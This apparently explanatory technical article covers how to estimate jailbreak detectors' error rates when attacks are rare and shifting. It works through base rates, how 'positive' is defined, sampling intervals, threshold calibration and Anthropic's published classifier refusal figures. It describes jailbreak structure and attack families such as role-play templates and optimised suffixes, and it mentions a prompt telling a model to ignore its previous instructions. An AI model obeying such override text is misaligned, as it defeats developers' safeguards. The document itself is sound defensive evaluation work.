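# Estimating the error rates of jailbreak detectors when attacks are rare and changing

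## What a jailbreak detector's error rates measure

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Meta defines jailbreaks as "malicious instructions designed to override the safety and security features" of a model, in the model card for its small, publicly downloadable detector *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, which is the wording meant to get the model past its training, and a payload, which is the harmful question or instruction. Some exploits work with almost any payload, so people can share and reuse them.

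A jailbreak detector is a program that looks for jailbreaks. Some detectors read only the prompt, some read signals from inside the language model as it processes the prompt, and some follow the response as the model writes it. Most produce a continuous number, the detector score (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AUROC*). The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it. In a usage example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. Real traffic also contains many inputs that fall between these two.

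A system can flag a query without refusing it. Sample output from Prompt Shields, a detector that Microsoft sells with its hosted models, shows a jailbreak that the system detected but did not filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two detectors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first detector passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second for a closer look, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The researchers measured these rates in shadow deployment, which means running a detector on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them.

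Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They let attacks through, and they flag harmless prompts, often because of a single term. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) gives examples of harmless historical or medical prompts that set off safety filters because they contained terms like "bomb" or "Nazi party".

### The rates and how they fit together

Suppose for the moment that every input is plainly either an attack or benign. Five quantities then describe a detector at work:

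- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it does not flag. One minus the FNR is the true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall.
- Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- The flag rate is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, whether attacks or not.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

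Every flag falls either on an attack or on a benign input, which gives an identity:

flag rate = prevalence × (1 − FNR) + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

The first term is the caught attacks as a share of all traffic, and the second is the false alarms. Precision is therefore the first term divided by the sum of both:

precision = prevalence × (1 − FNR) / flag rate

The FPR and the FNR both depend on the threshold. Raising it flags fewer benign users but misses more attacks, so an FNR means little without the corresponding FPR. Meta reports that its 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 has a recall of 97.5% at an FPR of 1% on the English part of a private benchmark, compared with 21.2% for the previous version at the same FPR.

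These two versions differ little on a popular summary measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), with values of 0.998 and 0.987. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a large share of users and that no operator would choose. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on twelve groups of jailbreaks and also found cases where AUROC was high but the detector missed most of a group at a strict threshold.

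### One attack in a thousand prompts

If a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, a detector with an FNR of 10% catches 900 attacks and misses 100. The other 999,000 prompts are benign, and the mix of attacks and false alarms the operator sees depends heavily on how many of these benign prompts the detector flags.

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flag rate | Precision |
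|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47.4% |

At an FPR of 1%, which sounds small, there are eleven false alarms for every attack caught. Computer-security specialists call the failure to expect this the base-rate fallacy. (The table holds the FNR fixed to isolate the effect. With a real detector the operator would usually get the lower FPR by raising the threshold, and would lose some of the 900.)

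The odds that a flagged prompt is an attack equal the odds of an attack in the traffic multiplied by TPR / FPR. If attacks were ten times rarer, at one prompt in 10,000, the precision of the detector with an FPR of 0.1% would fall to about 8%.

The true rate of attacks is poorly known. Cisco, which sells AI security products, writes that attacks are "usually below 0.1% of traffic", but it published no counts with that figure. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same calculation for defences against deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and stating the rate assumed. That seems right given the uncertainty. Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what happens when a prompt is flagged. An analyst may accept eleven wasted reviews for one real attack, while a service that refuses every flagged prompt would refuse harmless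 prompts from nearly 10,000 people.

Published tests seldom have as low a share of attacks as this traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which examines AI agents' sessions for signs that planted instructions have taken over the agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. On a test set that is half attacks, the detector in the first row of the table would have a precision of 99%. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%.

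### What counts as an attack

All these figures depend on being able to sort inputs into attacks and benign inputs. People who build detectors use different rules to do this, so they can label the same input differently even when nobody makes a mistake.

Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 applies the label "malicious" only to prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the prompt could do harm or the attack would work. Llama Guard 4, also from Meta, classifies the content of prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. Cunningham and colleagues label a whole exchange, prompt and response together, by whether it contains harmful content that the system should refuse. When they test the system against human attackers, they count a response as harmful if it meets at least half as many points on a grading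 rubric as the answer of a model without safeguards.

The disagreements show up in awkward cases. The table applies four possible meanings of "positive" to them.

| Case | Attempt to override | Harmful request | Successful jailbreak | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with a harmful request; the model refuses | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Jailbreak template with a harmless request | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
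| Blunt harmful question; the model refuses | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Blunt harmful question; the model answers | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |

How failed jailbreaks are counted affects the error rates most, because there may be many of them. In the earlier example of a million prompts and a detector with an FPR of 0.1%, it could be that only 50 of the 1,000 attempts would have succeeded, and that the detector flags 40 of those. The FNR is 10% if every attempt counts as a jailbreak, but 20% if only those that would have succeeded count. The second definition also makes the other 860 flagged attempts false positives, which raises the FPR from 0.1% to 0.19% and lowers precision from 47% to 2%, even though the detector, its threshold and its 1,899 flags are unchanged.

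Piet and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring their detector to block every successful jailbreak but leaving it free to treat unsuccessful ones as benign or malicious. Abbasi and colleagues exclude failed attacks from both rates and report them separately. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 21.8% of sessions in which an attack had failed. Counting those failed attacks as benign would have raised the reported FPR and made it depend on how many of them were in the test set.

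Flagging a jailbreak template wrapped around a harmless request, such as a famous role-play script followed by a question about pasta, counts as a correct detection under Meta's rule for Prompt Guard 2 but as a false alarm under a rule about harm. The training data in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) include such prompts, called "adversarial benign", to keep models from learning to refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation model, builds on the same idea and labels prompt harmfulness, response harmfulness and refusal separately. Separate labels seem safer, since an analyst can combine them later to fit the definition needed but cannot easily split a merged label.

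Templates also circulate with no request attached. Piet and colleagues went through 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had marked as jailbreaks and found 866 reusable exploits with no payload and 72 with one. The other 1,736, such as role-play scenarios that serve a single purpose, fit neither group by their definition.

Prompt Guard 2 is right to pass the blunt harmful question, and Llama Guard 4 is right to call it unsafe. If both were tested on a set full of such questions, Prompt Guard 2 would have a very high FNR for passing inputs that Meta never meant it to flag. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their TPR as the share of attack prompts detected. They make no claim about harm prevented, because their manual audit found that the labels in two public benchmarks of harmful responses did not reliably track actionable harm.

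### Unit, population and period

An error rate can be measured per prompt, exchange, conversation or user, and the choice changes the number a good deal. If a detector flags each benign prompt with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, then a benign conversation of 20 prompts has about a 2% chance of at least one flag, and a benign user who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance. In practice the flags are not independent. A toxicologist or a crime novelist will get many false alarms and most people will get none, so fewer users are wrongly flagged than the calculation suggests, and those who are will be flagged repeatedly.

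Likewise, the FNR per prompt does not measure how often a determined attacker succeeds. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten against a detector with an FNR of 10% has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. But if the operator suspends accounts after the first flag, the attacker may never reach the tenth attempt.

Units can also be smaller than a prompt. Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning each one. A long, harmless document then has many chances to trigger a flag, so the FPR per document will exceed the FPR per segment.

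Refusal rates are hard to compare when both the unit and the population differ, as they do for two figures from Anthropic. The earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported that its detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with their own figure of 0.05% of queries, measured on production traffic of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Some of the fall is surely real improvement. But when they ran a system of the earlier design with thresholds set to a common standard, it refused 0.073% of production queries, so much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.05% may come from the threshold and from what the two papers counted.

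The 0.05% figure is a flag rate rather than an FPR, so by the identity above it includes any real attacks the system caught. It is also hard to reconcile with Cisco's ceiling. If attacks made up 0.1% of the traffic and the system caught 90% of them, those catches alone would produce a flag rate of 0.09%, more than the reported 0.05%. The most likely explanation is that the companies are counting different attacks, since prevalence also depends on the definition of a positive. The Anthropic system looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is a much narrower class.

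### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Once the definitions stand still, traffic still moves, and different movements disturb different rates.

Benign traffic may include more prompts that resemble attacks when a new product feature brings in programmers or a school term brings in students. This raises the FPR without affecting the FNR. The agent detector from the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", benign sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a fixed attack rate of 2%, its precision fell from 0.117 to 0.039 as the share of hard negatives in benign traffic increased.

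Prevalence can change while the mix of attacks and the mix of benign inputs stay the same. For example, attention on a forum might triple the number of jailbreak attempts without changing the types of attack or their proportions. The FPR and FNR would not change, since each is a share within its own class, but precision and the flag rate would both rise. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, the technical paper behind Cisco's approach, takes this as a reason to promise customers a fixed FPR, because precision changes with prevalence.

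The attack mix can change. Attacks come in families, groups built in the same way, such as role-play templates or machine-optimised suffixes (strings of characters that a search program finds and appends to a request). The attack mix is the share of each family among all attacks in a period, and the overall FNR is an average weighted by those shares:

FNR = sum over families of (share of family × FNR of family)

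Suppose a detector misses 5% of role-play templates and 40% of optimised suffixes. Its FNR is 8.5% when there are nine templates for every suffix. With equal numbers it rises to 22.5%, though neither family has become harder to detect. An operator needs the FNR for each family to recompute the total when the mix of attacks changes.

Lastly, a new family of attacks can appear. It adds a term to the sum for which no labelled examples exist, so its FNR could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and reweighting old results cannot supply it. Whether a change is a new mix or a new family is partly a matter of judgement, since somebody has to decide whether this month's role-play script is a variant of last month's.

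Berlin argues for calibrating on benign traffic because attacks drift fast while benign inputs stay comparatively stable. Piet and colleagues are less sure that benign inputs are stable, and they list changing benign requests among the difficulties that a benchmark over time has to reproduce. They do assume that the label of a given prompt never changes. That is reasonable if the label records whether the prompt was an attempted jailbreak. If it records whether the attempt succeeded, the assumption holds only while the language model stays the same, as it does in their setup. Once a developer retrains the model, a template that used to work can fail, and the label of the same prompt then changes from positive to negative.

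### Where the mistakes are

The denominator of the false positive rate (FPR) is the number of benign inputs. Nearly all traffic is benign, so an operator can estimate that number closely with only a rough idea of how common attacks are. Nobody has counted the attacks, however, and their number is the denominator of the false negative rate (FNR).

Missed attacks are also harder to find than false positives. In the example with an FPR of 1%, the detector flags 10,890 prompts, including all 9,990 false positives. A reviewer who labels a few hundred randomly chosen flagged prompts can estimate fairly well what share are false positives. The 100 missed attacks are among the other 989,110 prompts, about one in every 9,900. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random has a 90% chance of finding no attacks. If the detector had missed 300 attacks, the chance of finding none would still be about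 three in four.

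## Estimating the false-positive rate from ordinary traffic

The most direct way to estimate an FPR is to draw inputs at random from the traffic, label them, and count how many of the benign ones the detector flagged. If it flagged x of the n benign inputs, the estimate is x/n. This requires no assumption about how common attacks are. But a usable detector flags so few benign inputs that most samples contain only a handful of false positives, or none, so a precise estimate requires labeling a large number of inputs.

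### Labelling a random sample

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate. For a random sample it is

standard error = √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / n)

When the FPR is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is about 1/√(n × FPR), where n is the number of benign inputs labeled and n × FPR is the expected number of false positives. The relative precision therefore depends on the number of false positives, and a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 of them. At an FPR of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the operator has to label about 200,000 benign inputs to find that many.

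Monitoring rare harms in other fields also requires large samples. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives the sample sizes at which a 95% upper limit should be only a tenth above the true rate. The sample is 5,711 when 5% of cases have the bad outcome and 29,799 when 1% do. By the same scaling, a rate of 0.05% would require a sample of about 600,000.

With fewer labels, the operator needs an interval that works for small counts, such as the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. After x false positives, its upper end is the FPR at which x or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the FPR at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The textbook interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can include impossible negative rates or have zero width. After one false positive among 2,000 benign inputs it runs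 from −0.05% to 0.15%, and after none it has zero width. In every row of this table the estimated FPR is 0.05%.

| Benign inputs labelled | False positives found | Exact 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.001% to 0.28% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.024% to 0.092% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.041% to 0.061% |

Even after 10,000 labels, the upper limit of the interval is seven times the lower limit. Exact intervals are also a little wider than necessary, since they contain the true rate at least 95% of the time and often more. An operator who has promised customers a maximum FPR will probably not mind the extra width.

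If the detector flags none of the n benign inputs, there is a shortcut. The chance of seeing no flags is (1 − FPR)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the FPR at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with small medical trials, gives the exact solution as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided interval used in the table would be about 3.7/n.)

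If a detector flags none of 5,000 benign inputs, its FPR is probably below 0.06%. It may still be well above zero, since a detector with an FPR of 0.05% would flag none of them about 8% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a similar warning about drug trials, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A detector logs every flag, so none are missed, but the 5,000 inputs may not resemble the detector's actual traffic, which is usually the bigger weakness.

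### Using the flag rate as an upper bound

The flag rate costs nothing to measure, because the detector's own log contains it. Rearranging the identity for the flag rate gives

FPR = (flag rate − prevalence × TPR) / (1 − prevalence)

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so the FPR is at most the flag rate divided by (1 − prevalence). If one input in 1,000 is an attack, this bound is only 0.1% higher than the flag rate in relative terms, so in practice the flag rate is an upper bound on the FPR.

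The bound is close only when false positives far outnumber caught attacks, so it becomes looser relative to the FPR as detectors improve. Even when attacks are rare in the traffic, they can make up much of what the detector flags. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the flag rate of 1.09% was close to the FPR of 1%, but the flag rate of 0.19% was nearly double the FPR of 0.1%. For a detector with an FPR of 0.05% and the same TPR of 90%, the flag rate is within 10% of the FPR only if fewer than about one input in 18,000 is an attack.

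The bound is nearly exact for an early Anthropic prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the version its red-teamers attacked would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Very little of that traffic could plausibly have come from people seeking weapons, so we can conclude without labelling any of it that nearly all of the refusals must have been false positives.

The flag rate is more likely to mislead when an operator tracks it over time. Suppose false positives stay at 0.03% of traffic while caught attacks rise from 0.02% to 0.04%. The flag rate rises from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the detector seems to be flagging more innocent users. An operator who uses the flag rate to compare two versions of a detector with the same FPR could also favor the one that misses more attacks.

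Blocking can also change the traffic. If the detector blocks a harmless prompt, the user may reword it and try three more times, so one misunderstanding can produce four flags. Shadow deployment avoids this because users never learn of the detector's decisions.

### Labelling only the flagged inputs

In a random sample, almost all the labels go to inputs that the detector did not flag, and these can never be false positives. The operator can skip them. It is enough to count all the flags, label a random sample of the flagged inputs, and calculate

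FPR = flag rate × (share of flagged inputs that are benign) / (1 − prevalence)

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges in a month and the detector flags 5,000 of them. Reviewers label 1,000 of the flagged exchanges, chosen at random, and find that 600 are benign. If 60% of all the flags are false positives, the detector wrongly flagged about 3,000 of nearly 10 million benign exchanges, an FPR of 0.030%.

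The exact 95% interval for the benign share is 57% to 63%, so the FPR lies between about 0.028% and 0.032%. The relative standard error is 2.6%. To match this precision with a random sample, the reviewers would have to find about 1,500 false positives, which would take around five million labels at a rate of one in every 3,333 exchanges. If they had labeled 1,000 random exchanges instead, they would have had a 74% chance of finding no false positives.

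The prevalence of attacks has little effect on the estimate, which is 0.0300% if there are almost no attacks and 0.0303% if 1% of all exchanges are attacks, which would be a very high rate. The 5,000 flags are a complete count, so they add no sampling error to an estimate for that month. If the estimate is for the detector's long-run rate, the number of flags is also subject to chance, which raises the relative standard error from 2.6% to 2.9%.

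The method works best when most flags are false positives. If only 5% were, labeling 1,000 flags would turn up about 50 false positives, and the relative standard error would be 14%. That is still far lower than the error from labeling the same number of randomly sampled requests.

The flagged inputs chosen for review have to be a random sample. Innocent users are more likely than attackers to appeal against a refusal, so a sample of appeals would overstate the benign share. Reviewing the highest scores first would probably understate it. The reviewers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an attack. If they reclassified 100 of the 600 benign exchanges as attacks because they looked like failed jailbreaks, the estimated false-positive rate would drop to 0.025%, well outside the interval.

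If the operator has kept the scores, the same labels also give the FPR at any higher threshold, because every input above that threshold was already flagged. They cannot give the FPR at a lower threshold, where the detector would also flag inputs that nobody has sampled. Before lowering the threshold, an operator can run the lower one in shadow deployment and label what it flags.

### When many inputs come from one user

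The intervals above assume that inputs are independent. But inputs from the same user are often alike, and some users send far more of the kind that detectors get wrong. For example, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26.05% on the much more specialised chemistry questions from GPQA.

Suppose an operator picks 10,000 users at random and labels 20 benign inputs from each. That makes 200,000 labels, but the effective sample size, here the number of independent inputs that would give the same precision, is smaller:

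effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of inputs per user, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's decisions on two inputs from the same user. If ρ is 0, decisions on the same user's inputs are no more alike than decisions on different users' inputs, and the effective sample size is the full 200,000. If ρ is 0.1, it is about 69,000, and if ρ is 0.5, it is about 19,000. If ρ is 1, the detector makes the same decision on all of a user's inputs, and the effective sample size is only 10,000.

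When a detector flags nothing, ρ cannot be estimated from the data. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* addresses this problem in three trials in which children received a dental varnish repeatedly and none had an adverse event linked to it. It calculates the rule-of-three limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If a detector flagged none of the 200,000 inputs, the same calculation would put the upper limit on its FPR at 0.0015%, 0.016% or 0.03%, respectively. Reporting all three seems more honest than reporting only the smallest.

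The interval from 0.028% to 0.032% is valid for that month's 10 million exchanges however the flags are spread among users, because the reviewers drew their 1,000 exchanges at random from a fixed list of 5,000. But it may be a poor forecast of the next month's FPR. If half of the 3,000 false positives came from one pharmaceutical company's automated script, the FPR would fall to about 0.015% when the company stopped running it.

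An operator can calculate an interval that allows for correlation between inputs from the same user by resampling users instead of inputs. A program draws users at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original data, recalculates the FPR from their inputs, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the data include only one very large customer, even this interval is unreliable, and it is better to report the FPR with and without that customer.

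### Nineteen more refusals in 5,000 conversations

Anthropic has published two measurements from ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the earlier one, which compared how many of 5,000 conversations the model refused with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a net increase of 19 conversations.

The paper's error bars use the normal approximation, as the textbook interval does. For 19 conversations out of 5,000, this gives an interval of 0.21% to 0.55%. With 19 events, the exact interval is fairly close, at 0.23% to 0.59%. Both intervals exclude zero, yet Anthropic's announcement of the paper describes the increase as not statistically significant.

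Part of the difficulty is that 19 is a difference between two counts. Some conversations may have drawn a refusal only with the classifiers, and others only without them. Statisticians call these the discordant pairs, and the uncertainty depends on their total number:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(refused only with + refused only without) / number of conversations

Each row of this table has the same net rise of 19.

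| Refused only with classifiers | Refused only without | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0.21 to 0.55 points |
| 40 | 21 | 0.07 to 0.69 points |
| 60 | 41 | −0.01 to 0.77 points |

Classifiers can block a response, but they cannot make a model answer a request it has refused. If the researchers applied the classifiers to a single set of responses, no conversation could have changed from refused to answered, so the first row applies and 19 blocked conversations show conclusively that the classifiers add refusals. If the model wrote a new response for each condition, random variation in its responses could have produced refusals in one run but not the other, as in the lower rows.

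A separate test in the same paper did use a single set of responses, to 1,000 chemistry-related queries from public chat logs. The model itself refused 3.6% of the queries, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The second figure is a direct count of 34 queries, with an exact interval of about 2.4% to 4.7%.

The announcement most likely called the 0.38-point difference "not significant" because Anthropic compared the two refusal rates as though they came from separate groups of conversations. Under that comparison, the difference is not significant whenever the two rates average more than about 1%. This loses the main advantage of testing both conditions on the same conversations. "Not significant" is also weak reassurance, because the exact interval allows for one extra refusal in every 170 conversations.

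### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are not like for like

The later measurement, the shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues, had a flag rate of 0.05%. Sampling error is probably not a problem for that figure, because even if the month's traffic had been only one million queries, the relative standard error would have been about 4.5%, ignoring repeated queries from the same users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the result as an 87% drop from the original system, but the two measurements differ in most respects.

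| | 2025 measurement | 2026 shadow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Rise in refusals over the unguarded model | Share of all queries flagged |
| Unit | Conversation | Query |
| Traffic | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Production traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Harm covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

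These differences bias the comparison in different directions. The 2026 figure can include queries that the model would have refused anyway, and the newer system's classifiers cover more kinds of weapon, so the system may have improved by more than the comparison suggests. But measuring flags per query rather than per conversation makes the improvement look larger. If a typical conversation had eight queries and flags fell independently, a flag rate of 0.05% per query would mean that about 0.4% of conversations had at least one flag, and the whole improvement would disappear. Flags cluster in practice, so the effect must be smaller, but the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much smaller.

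Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is the share of all traffic that was flagged. This error makes the company's detector look worse, because the true FPR could be well below 0.05%. In the example of the 10 million exchanges, which has the same flag rate, the FPR was 0.03%, but that relies on an invented figure of 60% for the share of flagged exchanges that were benign.

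The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a refusal rate of about 1.74% for a version with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, and the final system's 0.05% is 97% lower. It is only 32% lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own rebuild of the earlier design. They also report rates of 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate systems, both lower than the final system's rate. The comparison with the rebuild is the fairest, since the same team counted production queries for both systems. But their chart of these rates uses the first week after each system's deployment, so the traffic probably differed.

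A cleaner comparison is to run both systems in shadow deployment on the same traffic and label only exchanges that one system flags and the other does not. Suppose that on 10 million exchanges the old system flags 7,300 and the new one 5,000, with 4,000 in common. False positives among those 4,000 count equally against both systems, so reviewers need to sample only the 3,300 exchanges flagged by the old system alone and the 1,000 flagged by the new one alone. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second are benign, the new system has 2,140 fewer false positives, and its FPR is lower by about 0.021 percentage points.

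## Whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate on new traffic

Operators usually want to fix the FPR in advance. They commonly choose a target, such as 5% or 0.1%, and set the threshold so that only that share of known benign inputs scores above it. The FPR on live traffic can still miss the target, either by chance if the benign sample was small or because live traffic differs from the sample. In published tests, differences in traffic caused most of the deviation from the target.

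### Setting the threshold

The operator runs the detector on n benign inputs, called the calibration set, and uses the k-th highest score as the threshold. With 200 inputs and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

Suppose a new benign input comes from the same source as the other 200. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it if it ranks in the top ten. The probability of a false positive is therefore 10/201, or just under 5%. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, gives a similar short proof.

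This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. A single threshold has its own true FPR, and the theory of ranked samples gives its distribution:

true FPR ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1)

The true FPR follows a Beta distribution because it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With n = 200 and k = 10, its mean is 5.0% and its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of thresholds set this way have a true FPR between 2.4% and 8.4%.

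*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) found nearly the same spread in an experiment on detecting watermarks. Over 20 random splits of the data into sets of 200 and 800, thresholds with a nominal FPR of 5% had measured rates from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The formula predicts 1.7 points once it includes the test set's sampling error.

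The relative spread of the FPR is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of benign scores in the top tail. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, suggests that 1,000 calibration inputs are enough for most purposes, but its example allows an error rate of 10%. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold would be the highest of the 1,000 scores, and the standard deviation of the FPR would be as large as the FPR itself. Berlin calculates that it takes 64,000 benign inputs to keep the FPR within about 25% of a 0.1% target.

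An operator who has promised customers a maximum FPR of 5% cannot rely on the tenth-highest of 200 scores, because that threshold gives a true FPR above 5% about 45% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports simulations in which about half of the thresholds chosen in the usual way exceeded their target FPR, and recommends a stricter rank, chosen so that the probability of exceeding the target is small. To be 95% sure of staying under 5% with 200 benign inputs, the operator has to use the fifth-highest score. The average FPR is then only 2.5%, and the detector misses more attacks than it would at an FPR of 5%. For a target of 0.1%, the same guarantee requires at least 2,995 benign inputs, roughly what the rule of three gives.

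### The assumption behind the formula

These results assume that the calibration inputs and the live benign inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. A random sample of one month's benign traffic is exchangeable with the rest of it. A public collection of prompts, however large, is unlikely to be exchangeable with any company's traffic.

The operator also has to keep the calibration inputs out of the detector's training data. A detector tends to give low scores to benign inputs it was trained on, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low for new traffic.

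### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured detectors' FPRs when the calibration prompts came from a different source than the test prompts. They tested five detectors on four open chat models. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, is a simpler one that measures how improbable a prompt's text is. For each of the 20 detector-model pairs, they set a threshold with a nominal FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users.

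The table gives the measured FPR on ToxicChat, where every entry would be close to 5% if the thresholds had carried over.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

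On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded the target. The exception was again HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

Chance does not explain these results. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with only 200 calibration prompts, a measured FPR of up to about 9% would be unsurprising, but 16 of the 20 entries in the table are higher. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

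Some of the real-user prompts may also have been attacks mislabelled as benign. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers hardly changed the results. This check would miss subtler attacks, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain the results. MTK on Llama 2 flagged 20% of the supposedly benign WildChat prompts. For its true FPR to be 5%, about 16% of those prompts would have to be attacks, even if MTK caught every one.

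The more likely explanation is that the Dolly prompts were too easy. MTK and the linear probe gave them lower scores than real users' prompts, which produced a low threshold. Both detectors also use benign examples, either stored or for training, that included other Dolly prompts, so new Dolly prompts probably scored especially low. This can't be the full explanation, though, because windowed perplexity uses no such examples and still had an FPR of 12% to 17%.

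Thresholds calibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts mostly kept their false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts. With a target of 1%, the measured rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, which is about the variation to expect from 500 test prompts. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

The overshoot may be larger or smaller in other settings. The study used ToxicChat and WildChat in place of live traffic, and WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically. The chat models were small, and the researchers had to adapt some of the detectors to run on them. The 5% target FPR is also far higher than most services could tolerate. Still, the study shows that a reported FPR means little unless the report also gives the source of the benign prompts.

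### How the false-negative rate changes too

A threshold that is too low also catches more attacks, so a detector tested this way looks better than it is. MTK on Llama 2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. The Dolly threshold also flags nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts, so reporting 96.5% as the detection rate "at 5% FPR" would be misleading.

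A small change in the threshold can sharply change the detection rate for a single attack family. On Llama 2, MTK's detection of one family of suffix attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 false positives on 500 benign prompts. Most of the attacks in this family scored just below the stricter threshold, so lowering it slightly caught nearly all of them.

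This makes the sampling error of the threshold more serious. With 200 calibration inputs, 2.2 percentage points is only about 1.5 standard deviations of the true FPR. Two operators with the same detector, traffic and 5% target could draw different calibration samples, and one could catch the whole family while the other missed most of it. An operator should therefore report the FNR over a range of nearby thresholds as well as the chosen one.

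### When production traffic is easier

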